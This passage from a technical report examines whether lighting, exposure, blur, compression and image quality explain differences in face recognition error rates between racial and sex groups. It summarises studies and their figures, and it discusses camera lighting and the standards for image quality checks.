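The figures of 62% and 24% suggest that better exposure would remove much of the accuracy gap. If dark and bright photographs cause the gap, the paper's counts should show a smaller gap when both photographs come from the middle brightness band.

The overall FMR for a group is the average over all types of pair, weighted by the number of pairs of each type:

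overall FMR = Σ (pairs of a type × FMR of that type) / Σ (pairs of a type)

The paper lists 12 types of pair. For African American women, these contain about 306 million pairs and 1.0 million false matches, for an overall FMR of 0.327%. The same calculation for Caucasian men gives 0.010%, which matches the rate the researchers used to set the threshold.

| Group | FMR, all listed pairs | Multiple of Caucasian men's rate | FMR, both photographs in the middle band | Multiple of Caucasian men's rate |
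|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | 0.0100% | 1 | 0.0096% | 1 |
| Caucasian women | 0.0407% | 4.1 | 0.0359% | 3.7 |
| African American men | 0.0359% | 3.6 | 0.0374% | 3.9 |
| African American women | 0.327% | 33 | 0.3273% | 34 |

Discarding every dark and bright photograph leaves the gap almost unchanged. For African American women, removing the few very dark pairs lowers the error rate, but removing pairs of unequal brightness, which have a low error rate, raises it by about as much. The error rate for Caucasian men falls slightly without their over-exposed photographs, so the ratio between the two groups rises a little.

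The share of photographs in the middle band can be estimated from the pair counts, since n photographs form about n²/2 pairs. The band holds roughly 76% of African American women's photographs and 66% of Caucasian men's, so the women's photographs were better exposed by this definition.

Brightness plays a somewhat larger role in a different calculation. If African American women's photographs had the same mix of brightness bands as Caucasian men's, and each type of pair kept its own FMR, the women's overall FMR would fall by about a fifth, to about 0.26%, or 26 times the men's rate. Nearly all of that reduction comes from comparing middle photographs with bright or very bright ones. Taking a mixture of normal and over-exposed photographs is not a sensible way to reduce false matches, because it would cause more missed matches.

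The middle band is so wide that African American faces in it are probably still darker than Caucasian ones, which weakens both calculations. The paper reports d′ but not the FMR for its narrower windows, so the calculations cannot be repeated there. But the d′ values do not suggest that narrower bands would close the gap. For the whole middle band, d′ was 8.9 for Caucasian men and 8.2 for African American women, a difference of 0.7. The more even exposure in the window from 160 to 200 improved accuracy for both groups, raising d′ to 9.20 and 8.42, but did not narrow the difference, which was about 0.8.

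The size of the exposure effect also limits how much of the gap between groups it can explain. Across all the listed types of pair, African American women's FMR was at least 0.11%, while Caucasian men's was at most 0.061%. The men's highest figure came from a single false match among 1,650 pairs.

Brightness cannot explain the gap between men and women either. African American women's faces were slightly brighter than African American men's, but at middle exposure the women's false match rate was almost nine times the men's.

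The commercial recogniser ranked the groups differently. At middle exposure, its FMR was 0.0034% for African American men, about a third of the 0.0096% for Caucasian men. For African American women it was 0.0263%, about half the 0.0528% for Caucasian women. As in NIST's tests, the order of the groups depended on the recogniser, so lighting alone cannot have determined it.

### Skin tone and false matches among African American men

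Researchers can also test for an effect of light or skin by comparing people within one group, which keeps differences in race and sex from confusing the result. Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues (2020) did this in *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race*, using MORPH photographs of African American men. If dark skin causes false matches, the pairs of strangers with the highest similarity scores should contain more dark-skinned men than ordinary pairs do.

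The researchers took two samples of pairs from the non-mated score distribution. One came from the centre, where false matches do not occur at any usual threshold, and the other from just above the score that gives an FMR of 1 in 10,000. Three people who did not know which sample a photograph belonged to rated the skin tone in each photograph from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

The two samples had nearly the same distribution of ratings. In both, V was the most common rating, followed by IV, VI and III, and almost no images were rated I or II. The result was similar for ArcFace and an older recogniser. The researchers found no clear evidence that darker skin causes a higher false match rate.

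Differences in lighting might have affected the ratings, so the team used the grey background to correct the colours, then collected new ratings from six people and from software. The two samples again had generally consistent ratings, according to the 2023 review by Pangelinan and colleagues.

The ratings remained noisy. In the first round of ratings in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer, 2021), all three raters agreed on only 36% of the photographs from the centre and 31% of those from the high-scoring sample. Correcting the colours improved consistency only slightly. Such random errors make it harder to detect a real difference between two samples.

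The samples were also small, with 500 pairs in each for ArcFace. Samples of that size could easily miss an effect as large as the one in Wu and colleagues' counts. Among African American men, pairs in which both photographs came from the two darkest bands made up 6.2% of all non-mated pairs and 7.6% of false matches. In samples of 500, those rates would give about 31 and 38 dark pairs, a difference that chance alone often produces.

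The two studies are therefore compatible. Krishnapriya and colleagues found good evidence against a large effect of skin tone on false matches among these men, but they could not have detected an effect as small as the one Wu and colleagues found for dark photographs. They did not test women, whose false match rate was much higher. A comparison among African American men also cannot directly explain the difference between them and Caucasian men.

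Pairs of men with the same skin tone rating were more common in the high-scoring sample, which supports the idea that recognisers respond to similarity in brightness or colour. Two men can resemble each other in this way whether their skin is light or dark.

### Adjusting for image quality in general

Brightness is only one aspect of image quality. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested whether quality as a whole explains differences between groups. The study used eight recognisers and images of 4,991 computer-generated people from 18 ancestry groups. Some images resembled passport photographs, and others security camera frames.

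Geradts fitted a statistical model to the non-mated scores. The effect of ancestry was 0.42 standard deviations. Correcting for image quality, gender, age, glasses, headwear and facial hair reduced it to 0.35, so these factors together accounted for only about a sixth of the effect.

Artificial faces are an imperfect test because one image generator made people in some groups look too much alike. Geradts removed 70% of its West African faces as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of its Northern European ones. With a second generator, the differences between groups were about half as large.

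Poor image quality did matter for artificial faces, where the groups hardly differed in passport photographs but differed widely in security camera images. The effect was much smaller when Geradts degraded real photographs to security camera quality: the ratio of the highest group FMR to the lowest rose only from 2.8–3.6 to 3.2–3.9, depending on the recogniser. The wide gaps in good real photographs agree with NIST's results for application portraits.

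*Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues, 2019) had reached a similar conclusion using 53,231 MORPH photographs and four recognisers. In all four, African Americans had higher scores than Caucasians for both non-mated and mated pairs, so they had more false matches and fewer missed matches. For one recogniser, d′ was almost the same for the two groups (6.69 and 6.59).

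The researchers checked the photographs with software based on the international guidelines for passport pictures. About 48% of the African American photographs passed, compared with 57% of the Caucasian ones. Brightness seemed to explain much of the difference, although a brightness check can itself penalise dark skin.

When the researchers kept only the photographs that passed, accuracy improved in both groups. In this collection, better photographs mainly reduced missed matches, because fewer mated pairs had very low scores. The difference in photograph quality between the groups did not explain the differences between their score distributions.

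### Selecting evenly lit pairs of women's photographs

In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) examined mated pairs more closely, using the MORPH photographs of women. These form more than 33,000 Caucasian mated pairs and 82,572 African American ones. They left out men to avoid the effects of facial hair, and compared faces with a version of ArcFace trained on a larger collection.

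In these photographs, the Caucasian women had lower mated scores than the African American women, averaging about 0.72 compared with 0.76. In the Maryland tests, by contrast, darker skin was associated with lower mated scores.

Over-exposure of light skin may explain part of the reversal. In 411 of the photographs of Caucasian people, at least half of the facial skin was brighter than level 240, which is close to pure white.

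The researchers measured the gap with d′, which here compares the mated scores of the two groups rather than the mated and non-mated scores of one group. A value of 0 means that both groups have the same average score. The starting value was about 0.52. The researchers then used three methods to select pairs with more even lighting and recalculated the gap.

The researchers measured the difference in brightness within each pair of photographs by subtracting the median skin brightness of one from that of the other. They matched each Caucasian pair with an African American pair that had the same difference, then kept the matches with the smallest differences. This method does not require good exposure, since two equally dark photographs have a difference of 0.

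The researchers also selected pairs by the shape of each photograph's brightness distribution, a graph of how many skin pixels have each brightness level. The graph can have one or more peaks. A single peak often indicated a poor photograph, so they selected pairs in which neither photograph had only one. Among Caucasian women the single peak was usually close to white, while among African American women it could also be at the dark end, between about 30 and 90.

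To match pairs between the groups by overlap, the researchers looked for an African American pair whose two brightness graphs resembled those of a Caucasian pair, again leaving out photographs with a single peak. They measured overlap by adding up the smaller of the two values at each brightness level and dividing by the sum of the larger values, so identical graphs give 1. For example, if one face's pixels are 20% dark, 50% medium and 30% bright, and the other's are 40%, 40% and 20%, the overlap is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2) / (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.67.

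| Pairs selected | Number per group | Change in Caucasian average score | Change in African American average score | Change in the gap (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest brightness difference | 10,000 | +3.7% | +2.0% | −24.2% |
| Smallest brightness difference | 1,000 | +4.2% | +1.4% | −46.8% |
| No single-peaked photographs | 5,000 | +3.5% | +1.2% | −39.6% |
| No single-peaked photographs, and at least one with three or more peaks | 3,000 | +4.7% | +1.3% | −57.6% |
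| Most similar graphs across the groups | 4,000 | +3.6% | +1.6% | −32.7% |
| Most similar graphs across the groups | 1,000 | +5.9% | +3.7% | −30.6% |

All three methods raised the scores of both groups, and they narrowed the gap because they raised the scores of Caucasian women more. The largest reduction, 57.6%, brought d′ down to about 0.22.

The results support removing washed-out photographs more than matching the two groups' brightness. Excluding single-peaked photographs reduced the gap by 39.6%. Adding close matching of the brightness graphs reduced it by about 33% at most, and stricter matching did not help. If unequal brightness between the groups were the main cause, closer matching should have reduced the gap more.

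The study also selected pairs by brightness rather than changing the light. Two photographs with nearly identical brightness may come from the same police station, or from dates close together, so the person may have the same hairstyle and look the same age in both. Any of these similarities would raise the mated score without better lighting. The study did not control for the time between photographs, so its percentages do not measure the share of the gap that lighting causes.

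The selected pairs were also a small part of the collection. The 1,000 Caucasian pairs with the smallest brightness differences were about 3% of the total, and the 3,000 pairs that gave the largest reduction were about 9%. A police force or passport office has to recognise the people in the remaining photographs too. Because the study reports average scores and d′ rather than the FNMR, it is unclear how many missed matches more even lighting would prevent.

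## Experiments that change one image condition at a time

Sorting photographs by brightness cannot isolate the effect of light, because a dark mugshot may also differ from a bright one in its camera, its date or the person's hairstyle. An experiment can isolate the effect of one condition by changing only that condition. For example, if two photographs of the same person (a mated pair) have a similarity score of 0.70, and the score falls to 0.55 after someone blurs one of them, the blur caused the drop.

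Researchers compare how much each group's scores drop when the image condition changes. If blur lowers mated scores by 0.15 in both groups, it harms them equally, but if the drop is 0.15 in group A and 0.25 in group B, it harms B more. The reason may still be unclear, because the experiment does not change who is in the picture. The cause could be B's skin, hair or makeup, or the recogniser's training.

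Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, argue for experiments because it is almost impossible to assemble a collection of existing photographs in which every group has roughly the same mixture of ages, poses and lighting. Experiments are less realistic, however. A dim room may add motion blur and noise to a picture as well as darken it, and a test that changes only one of these effects leaves out the others.

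### Real faces under switched lights

In the most realistic experiments, researchers photograph the same person while flashes fire from different directions. Carnegie Mellon University built the best-known such collections. PIE (short for pose, illumination and expression) has more than 40,000 images of 68 people under 43 lighting conditions. Its successor, Multi-PIE, has images of 337 people under 19 lighting conditions. The flashes fire within about a second, so the person's expression and hairstyle hardly change.

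These collections are well suited to studying light direction. Suppose each cheek faces 45 degrees to the side. With a flash straight ahead, both cheeks receive 71% of the light that would reach a surface facing the flash. If the flash moves 60 degrees to the left, the cheek on that side receives 97% and the other gets no direct light. Early recognisers often failed to match two such photographs of one person, but modern networks match them much more reliably.

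PIE and Multi-PIE are of little use for studying overall brightness, because neither has a series of images in which only the amount of light changes. Moving the flash changes both shadows and brightness. In the example, the average brightness of the two cheeks falls from 71% to 48%.

We can learn even less from these experiments about differences between groups. Only about 3% of the people in Multi-PIE, roughly ten, were African American. If side lighting made a recogniser fail on one of them, the group's error rate would rise by about ten percentage points.

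### Brightening and darkening a finished photograph

Most experiments instead alter the files of ordinary photographs, so they can include far more people. In *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2021) tested four recognisers on the MORPH mugshots. For each sex and for Black and White people, they formed 3,000 mated and 3,000 non-mated pairs. They degraded one photograph in each pair to imitate comparing a poor probe with a good reference. They fixed the false match rate at 1%, so their results measure missed matches.

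The researchers brightened photographs by multiplying every pixel value by a factor and capping the result at 255. The table gives the percentage of mated pairs (two photographs of the same person) that ArcFace and another recogniser, LightCNN, failed to match.

| Brightness factor | ArcFace, White | ArcFace, Black | LightCNN, White | LightCNN, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (original) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
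| 1.5 | 8.07 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 2.0 | 56.17 | 14.50 | 12.73 | 3.63 |
| 2.5 | 83.93 | 39.93 | 47.40 | 20.60 |

Accuracy was almost equal for the two groups at first, and brightening the images reduced it much more for White people. The other two recognisers showed the same pattern at a brightness factor of 1.5. One missed 29% of White pairs and 8% of Black pairs, and the other missed 72% of White pairs and 21% of Black pairs.

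Brightness is capped at 255, which probably explains most of the difference. In MORPH, Wu and colleagues measured an average face brightness of 188 for Caucasian men and 139 for African American men. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 282 and 208, so much of an average Caucasian man's face turns white while an average African American man's face stays within range.

Majumdar and colleagues tried no factor below 1, so they did not test darkened images. Darkening a finished file would in any case imitate underexposure poorly, because it shrinks the signal and the noise together. In the earlier worked example, a pixel on the darker face collected about 860 electrons, for a signal-to-noise ratio of 29. With a quarter of the exposure, it would collect 215 electrons, for a ratio of about 15. Darkening the file to the same level would keep the ratio near 29, apart from rounding errors. The two pictures would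 look equally dark, but the underexposed one would be twice as noisy, and the sensor's own electronic noise would widen the difference.

Brightening a file comes closer to real overexposure, because saturation destroys detail in both cases. But a given increase in pixel values represents a larger increase in light. With the usual sRGB tone curve, raising a face from level 139 to 208, a factor of about 1.5, is equivalent to giving the camera about 2.4 times as much light.

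### Blur, noise and low resolution

The same study blurred the photographs, added noise and reduced their resolution. The table shows the percentage of mated pairs missed, by sex. Blur strength is the width of the blurring filter, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

| Change to one photograph | ArcFace, men | ArcFace, women | LightCNN, men | LightCNN, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
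| None | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Blur, strength 2.4 | 0.70 | 3.07 | 0.27 | 1.57 |
| Blur, strength 4.0 | 18.93 | 36.47 | 15.30 | 27.73 |
| Random noise, strongest level shown | 5.90 | 9.34 | 0.37 | 1.47 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 3% of pixels | 28.30 | 44.14 | 0.17 | 1.20 |
| Resolution 32 × 32 | 30.57 | 38.00 | 0.30 | 1.37 |
| Resolution 28 × 28 | 90.37 | 86.13 | 1.07 | 4.83 |

The gap between men and women usually widened as blur increased, but this does not prove that blur damages women's photographs more. Between blur strengths of 2.4 and 4.0, ArcFace's gap grew from 2.4 to 17.5 percentage points. If mated scores follow a bell curve, both groups' averages moved towards the threshold by about the same amount, 1.58 standard deviations for men and 1.53 for women. More of the women's pairs were already close to the threshold, so a similar shift pushed more of them below it.

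Blur and salt-and-pepper noise reduced accuracy more for White pairs than for Black pairs. Ordinary random noise affected the two groups about equally, as did low resolution when ArcFace was used. The choice of recogniser made a much larger difference than race or sex. At 28 × 28 pixels, ArcFace failed to match about 90% of men's pairs, while LightCNN failed to match 1%.

*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) tested the kind of search police run with security camera images. It also used MORPH, with three newer recognisers. Each person's most recent photograph was the probe, and the older ones went into the gallery. The researchers blurred the probes at five strengths, or reduced them from 224 × 224 pixels to as little as 28 × 28, and recorded how often the top match was the wrong person.

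At the strongest blur, ArcFace ranked a wrong person first in more than 1% of searches for both African American and Caucasian women. At 28 × 28 pixels, the rate for women was above 10%. The gap between the sexes was much larger than the gap between the races. Women again had a smaller margin for error even in good photographs. With equal numbers of people and images, d′ was about 6.8 for both groups of women, 8.4 for Caucasian men and 9.6 for African American men.

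These wrong identifications happened because blur and low resolution lowered the right person's score below a stranger's, while scores between strangers hardly changed. In a search that always returns the most similar face, a poor photograph can implicate someone else, even if the same photograph would only cause a missed match at a border gate. Everyone in this test was in the gallery, so these rates don't cover searches for people who are not in it.

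*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) tested whether software could determine if the person in a probe image was in the gallery. Blurred or low-resolution probes made older networks considerably less accurate, but newer ones remained accurate.

Making a model more tolerant of low-resolution images does not necessarily make its error rates more equal across groups. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) reports that training on low-resolution faces did not systematically reduce the differences in false match rates on the RFW test set. African faces had the highest rate throughout, and Caucasian faces had by far the lowest.

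When Geradts degraded the RFW photographs to security camera quality, the gaps between groups in false match rates again grew only a little. The highest group's rate was 6 to 19 times the lowest group's with the original photographs, depending on the recogniser, and 9 to 20 times with the degraded ones. Size, blur, noise and compression all changed at once, so the test cannot show which caused the increase.

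### Compression

Researchers can reproduce compression exactly because it is applied to finished files. For *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?* (2022), Yucer, Poyser and colleagues compressed the RFW photographs with JPEG and tested versions of ArcFace on them. They grouped people by skin type and by features such as lip and eyelid shape. The table gives the percentage of pairs classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%. JPEG quality runs from 0 to 100.

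| Skin type | Original | Quality 15 | Quality 5 | Quality 5, after training on compressed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (lightest) | 92.86 | 86.88 | 72.43 | 79.57 |
| II | 96.33 | 89.98 | 68.45 | 85.93 |
| III | 93.98 | 86.07 | 67.05 | 79.93 |
| IV | 94.07 | 87.72 | 67.28 | 79.23 |
| V | 94.85 | 85.98 | 60.32 | 76.97 |
| VI (darkest) | 94.82 | 86.55 | 61.75 | 77.72 |

When images were compressed to quality 5, accuracy fell by about 34 points for the two darkest skin types (V and VI) and by 20 to 28 points for the others. Types V and VI had started with higher accuracy than types I, III and IV, so the compression harmed the groups unequally. But few systems would compress images so severely. At quality 15, the accuracy losses for types II and V differed by only 2.5 points, and at quality 95 compression had no noticeable effect. Training on compressed images reduced the losses for every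 group, but the darkest types still had the lowest accuracy.

Unlike the blur in Bhatta and colleagues' test, severe compression also raised false match rates, and it did so most for people with darker skin. Part of the cause was the way JPEG stores colour. It normally keeps one colour value for each block of four pixels, while every pixel keeps its own brightness. When Yucer and colleagues kept the colour of every pixel, false match rates fell in all categories. (The abstract describes this as an improvement in the false match rate of up to 15.95%. That figure is actually the reduction in the spread of false match rates between categories, from 3.91 to 3.28.)

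Later work finds a less regular pattern, in which errors do not rise steadily as skin gets darker. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, compressed face images to 1,024 bytes, about the space available in a barcode on a travel document. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent. The JPEG 2000 format widened the gap in this rate between skin tones by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points, and no other format widened it by more than 1.7 points.

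JPEG 2000 widened the gap most at that size and also gave the worst accuracy overall. At 512 bytes, ordinary JPEG produced gaps of 8.3 to 12.3 points between ethnic groups in one collection, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for a format the researchers designed themselves. Both researchers work for Innovatrics, a face recognition developer.

### Face detectors on damaged images

Damage to an image can also stop the system from finding the face. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) damaged 66,662 photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five strengths each. They sent the five million damaged images to detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They counted an error when a detector found a different number of faces in the damaged copy than in the original.

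One of the four collections, made from videos of paid actors, had labels for skin type and lighting. In that collection, the error rate was 9.7% for darker skin and 8.5% for lighter skin. It was 12.5% for dim frames and 7.8% for bright ones. Errors were also more common for older people and, in most collections, for men.

*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) added three academic detectors and a stricter measure that also compares the position of the detected face. All six detectors were less reliable for darker skin, and five were less reliable for dim frames.

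Only the damage was experimental. The skin types and lighting were labels on existing videos, and the researchers do not draw conclusions about cause. Their image counts show why caution is necessary: 36% of the frames of darker-skinned people were dim, compared with 21% for lighter-skinned people. Suppose everyone had an error rate of 12.5% in dim frames and 7.8% in bright ones, whatever their skin. Those shares alone would give 9.5% for darker skin and 8.8% for lighter skin, which is about 60% of the observed gap. (This slightly overstates the effect of light, because the dim frames' error rate already reflects their larger share of darker-skinned people.)

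The odds of an error were 1.09 times as high for darker skin in bright frames, but only 1.03 times as high in dim ones. The test compared the detector's result on each damaged copy with its result on the original frame, so a face missed in both did not count as an error. The figures therefore don't rule out that dim light itself makes detection less accurate for darker-skinned people.

Experiments on matching can lose difficult faces in a similar way. Bhatta and colleagues gave their recognisers already aligned faces, whereas a deployed system might have failed to find the smallest ones. The commercial recogniser in Geradts's study rejected 22% of the artificial images at its default minimum eye distance, and 3.3% after Geradts lowered the minimum.

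### Artificial faces under different lights

Researchers can change the apparent group of an artificial face as well as the lighting. Liang and colleagues began with 100 random faces from an image generator and made six versions of each, one male and one female for each of three groups (Black, East Asian and White). They then varied pose, age, expression and lighting separately, which gave 10,200 images. A second neural network relit each face from above, below, left and right.

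Artificial faces do not belong to real people, so no record can confirm that two images show the same person. The researchers instead asked nine people to judge each of 48,000 image pairs and used their combined answers as ground truth. They then tested three face recognition systems.

All three recognisers had their lowest error rates on White faces. But when the lighting changed, accuracy was reasonably consistent between groups, except that one recogniser did clearly worse on Black and East Asian women. Pose and expression affected the recognisers more than lighting did. The direction of light therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of the gap for these recognisers.

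The test could have missed smaller effects. Its lighting comparison used about 500 mated and 1,500 non-mated pairs per group, too few to measure a false match rate close to the 1 in 100,000 that deployed systems may require. The comparison changed the direction of a fairly strong light, so it did not test dim light or underexposure.

Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025) later attributed a much larger role to lighting. In *GANDiff-FR*, they generated 10,000 images of artificial people from five groups, controlling light, pose and expression separately. They attributed 42% of the remaining gap between groups to lighting, 31% to pose and 27% to expression.

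The evidence for those percentages is weak. They add up to 100%, which leaves no share for skin, facial features or the recogniser's training. The paper also gives no error rates for each lighting condition, so readers cannot check how much side lighting reduced accuracy for each group. Its main results are inconsistent too. ArcFace matched 98.2% of White and 93.8% of South Asian mated pairs, its best and worst results among the five groups. That is a gap of 4.4 points, but the paper reports 6.3.

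Image generators also have trouble changing only one attribute. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their generator sometimes altered other attributes or added visible flaws. A relighting network may smooth the skin, move a wrinkle or change the apparent shape of the nose, and the recogniser would then respond to a slightly different face. Human judges could miss a subtle change in texture, though they would catch a large change of identity.

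Such side effects may be larger for dark skin. *True to Tone?* compared the skin tones of virtual humans with those in the original photographs under three lighting set-ups. The error was similar in all three for the two lightest of six skin tone classes, but for the darkest class the median error rose from 11 degrees to 54 on the individual typology angle, the skin tone measure that combines lightness and yellowness. Some of that increase is the normal effect of light on apparent colour. But if relighting also distorts dark skin more than light skin, researchers could mistake the software's error for an effect of lighting on recognition.

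## Changing the lighting, the camera and the quality check

A border agency or passport office can change the real light before taking a picture, so it does not need software to relight the face afterward. At DHS's 2022 rally, systems matched about 95% of people correctly, and a DHS representative attributed 75% of the errors to image capture, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face image quality standard draft released along with assessment tool*. The 75% figure covers everyone, so it does not show how much better capture would narrow the gap between groups.

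### A camera that adjusts to each face

Wu and colleagues propose adjusting the light for each person until face brightness is between 160 and 205. They compare this with commercial iris scanners, which control their own illumination and check each image as they take it. The paper does not specify a design, but a working system could follow these steps:

1. The camera takes a trial picture, and a detector finds the face.
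2. Software picks out the skin pixels and averages their brightness.
3. The software calculates how much more or less light the camera needs.
4. The system changes the lamp, shutter or lens opening and takes another picture.
5. It measures the new picture, and stops if the brightness is in range or if it has used up its attempts.

The third step has to undo the camera's tone curve, because stored brightness is not proportional to light. For the usual sRGB curve, a stored value V corresponds to this share of the maximum signal:

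x = ((V / 255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

The middle of the target range, level 182, corresponds to 47% of the maximum light. In the earlier example, the darkest face was at level 83, or 8.6% of the maximum light, so it needs about 5.4 times as much light. The lightest face, at level 231, needs about 58% of the light it had. A system that divided 182 by 83 would increase the light 2.2 times, and the darkest face would reach only level 120.

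One correction may not be enough. If part of a face has saturated at 255, the average pixel value understates how bright the face was, so the first reduction is too small.

Increasing the light 5.4 times is also difficult. In an office lit at 600 lux, lamps alone would have to provide about 3,200 lux. A system could instead double the light and keep the shutter open 2.7 times as long, at some risk of motion blur. Flash is another option. For *A Skin Tone Annotated Face Image Dataset for Studying Demographic Variability*, Busch, Kibler and colleagues (2026) used flash power and lens opening to vary the exposure from one quarter to four times the normal level. That 16-fold range is wider than the 9.3-fold difference in reflectance between the darkest and lightest faces measured in Maryland.

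The loop cannot start if the detector misses the face, and the Haar cascade in the kiosk tests missed dark faces most often. A system could address this by taking trial pictures at several exposures and searching each one for a face, or by using a better detector.

Wu and colleagues drew their brightness target from archived mugshots and did not rephotograph anyone under adjusted light. Adjusting the light would probably bring a modest benefit, since d′ differed by no more than about 0.3 between the best and worst brightness windows they compared. The gain could be larger at a badly lit kiosk, where many faces fall well outside those windows.

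### Diffuse light, high dynamic range and infrared

A small lamp produces small, intense highlights on the skin. A softbox, a lamp behind a large sheet of translucent fabric, spreads the same light over a bigger area. A softbox 90 cm across has 81 times the area of a bare lamp 10 cm across, so on perfectly smooth skin its reflection would be 81 times dimmer at each point. Real skin is rough and already spreads the reflection, so the improvement is smaller. Softboxes on both sides of the camera also fill the shadows in the eye sockets. Busch, Kibler and colleagues used two softboxes, following the international standard's guidance for face images in travel documents.

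Diffuse light should help with dark skin in particular, because surface glare is a larger share of the light that dark skin reflects. However, diffusing the light does not make up for having too little of it, and the diffusing fabric absorbs some of the lamp's output.

Setting the exposure from the face stops a white wall or a dark curtain from making the face too dark or too bright. Manufacturers may not notice when this fails for some skin tones, because traditional test charts consist of flat colour patches. Borek, Limbocker and Monk (2026) point out in *Toward Fair and Accurate Camera Testing* that these charts include few skin tones and do not test automatic exposure, white balance or focus, which now commonly depend on detecting a face. Borek and Limbocker work for Imatest, which sells test charts, and Monk created the Monk Skin Tone scale.

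If there is a window behind the person, exposing for the face turns the window white and can spread haze over the picture. High dynamic range (HDR) capture instead combines several exposures. Suppose the window sends the camera 500 times as much light as a dark face does. If the window just fills a pixel that holds 10,000 electrons, the face produces 20 electrons, for a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4.5. A second frame with 50 times the exposure gives the face 1,000 electrons and a ratio of about 32. The software takes the face from the second frame and the window from the first. If the person moves between frames, the edges of the face may blur or double.

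Near-infrared lamps reduce the difference in reflectance itself. Melanin's absorption falls as wavelength increases, roughly in proportion to the wavelength to the power of −3.3. In the earlier example with red light, 87% of the light remained after two crossings of the epidermis in fair skin and 19% in dark skin. At 850 nanometres, a common wavelength for infrared lamps, the same calculation gives about 94% and 49%. People cannot see this light, so a device can add plenty of it without dazzling them.

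An infrared picture does not show skin colour, so it is unsuitable for a passport portrait. Existing passport and police photographs were taken in visible light, so a recogniser must be able to match infrared images to them. Infrared also does not prevent all false matches between people who look alike. Apple's Face ID uses infrared, and some Chinese users still reported that other people could unlock their phones.

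No published study appears to compare recognition errors by group for HDR or near-infrared capture. The case for both rests on physics, and it is stronger for missed matches and failures to acquire than for false matches, because false match rates differ widely between groups even in good portraits.

### Equal brightness or natural colour

The DHS-funded researchers Vemury and Sirotin have a different aim from Wu and colleagues. They want cameras to reproduce each person's skin colour accurately, and they measure the error as a distance on the CIELAB scale:

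ΔE = √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²)

A difference of about 2.3 is just noticeable. If a person's skin measures L* = 35, a* = 15 and b* = 16, and the photograph shows 47, 12 and 20, the error is √(144 + 9 + 16) = 13, which anyone would notice.

To calibrate a camera, a technician photographs a chart of known colours and adjusts the colour processing to minimise the total error across the patches. Because many charts lack the darkest skin tones, Vemury and Sirotin suggest one with patches in realistic skin hues, evenly spaced across the full range of lightness measured on real faces. They have not reported whether a camera calibrated this way makes fewer recognition errors.

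International passport guidance, quoted by Wu and colleagues, also asks for "appropriate brightness and contrast that show skin tones naturally".

The two aims conflict more than one might expect. The table shows how bright a face would be in an accurate sRGB picture, where a perfectly white surface has a value of 255, and how much more light the face would need to reach the middle of Wu and colleagues' range.

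| Skin | L* | Face brightness in an accurate picture | Extra light needed to reach 182 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest face measured in Maryland | 23 | 55 | 12.3 times |
| Average of Lu and colleagues' African participants | 39.6 | 93 | 4.2 times |
| Average of their Caucasian participants | 61.2 | 148 | 1.6 times |
| Lightest face measured in Maryland | 66 | 160 | 1.3 times |

Only the lightest face reaches the bottom of the range from 160 to 205. An accurate camera would put nearly everyone below it, and a camera that put everyone in the range would make nearly everyone look too light, above all people with dark skin. (Photographs include some surface shine that a colormeter largely excludes, so the real values would be somewhat higher, but not by enough to remove the conflict.)

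Equal brightness gives every face a strong signal and a similar number of brightness levels for fine detail. Accurate colour lets a border officer compare the portrait with the person, and it avoids lightening dark-skinned people in their identity documents. It also makes pictures from different cameras consistent. Equal brightness would also make them consistent, but only if it were applied to both photographs in a comparison. The large difference in brightness between a probe at level 182 and an accurate passport portrait at level 55 would lower mated scores.

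A camera can avoid part of this conflict because it gathers light before it sets the brightness of the final picture. It could give a dark face enough light for a clean signal, store the result with more than 256 brightness levels, and then darken the picture by a known amount to restore the natural colour. The portrait would look right and have less noise than one taken in weak light. The recogniser could use the brighter version if the system treated the reference image the same way. Neither group of researchers has tested this arrangement or compared the two aims on the same people.

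### What quality software measures

Many systems automatically check a picture's quality before accepting it. The international standard for these checks, ISO/IEC 29794-5, came out in 2025, a year after its free reference software, Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ). The EU needs such a standard for its Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025 and records the faces of travellers at the external borders of the Schengen area. EU law requires these images to meet an international standard for frontal portraits.

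OFIQ finds the face, locates 98 points on it, levels the eyes and separates skin from hair, glasses and background. It then calculates two kinds of result. The unified quality score, from 0 to 100, predicts how useful the image will be for recognition. It comes from MagFace, a neural network trained so that clearer faces produce longer embeddings. (Cosine similarity ignores this length, so it is free to carry information about quality.)

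The standard also defines 27 component measures, each for one aspect of the picture, such as head pose, sharpness or an open mouth. Several concern light:

- average brightness and its variation;
- underexposure and overexposure;
- dynamic range;
- evenness of illumination;
- natural colour.

The components help staff correct a bad picture. *Why Your Passport Photo Matters More Than You Think* (EINSTEIN Consortium, 2026) argues that telling applicants only that their photograph failed is of little use. NIST also recommends using these measures to look for defects that occur even when people pose correctly. For example, if one kiosk repeatedly underexposes dark-skinned travellers, its operator should fix the lighting instead of asking each traveller to try again.

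### Whether darker faces get lower scores

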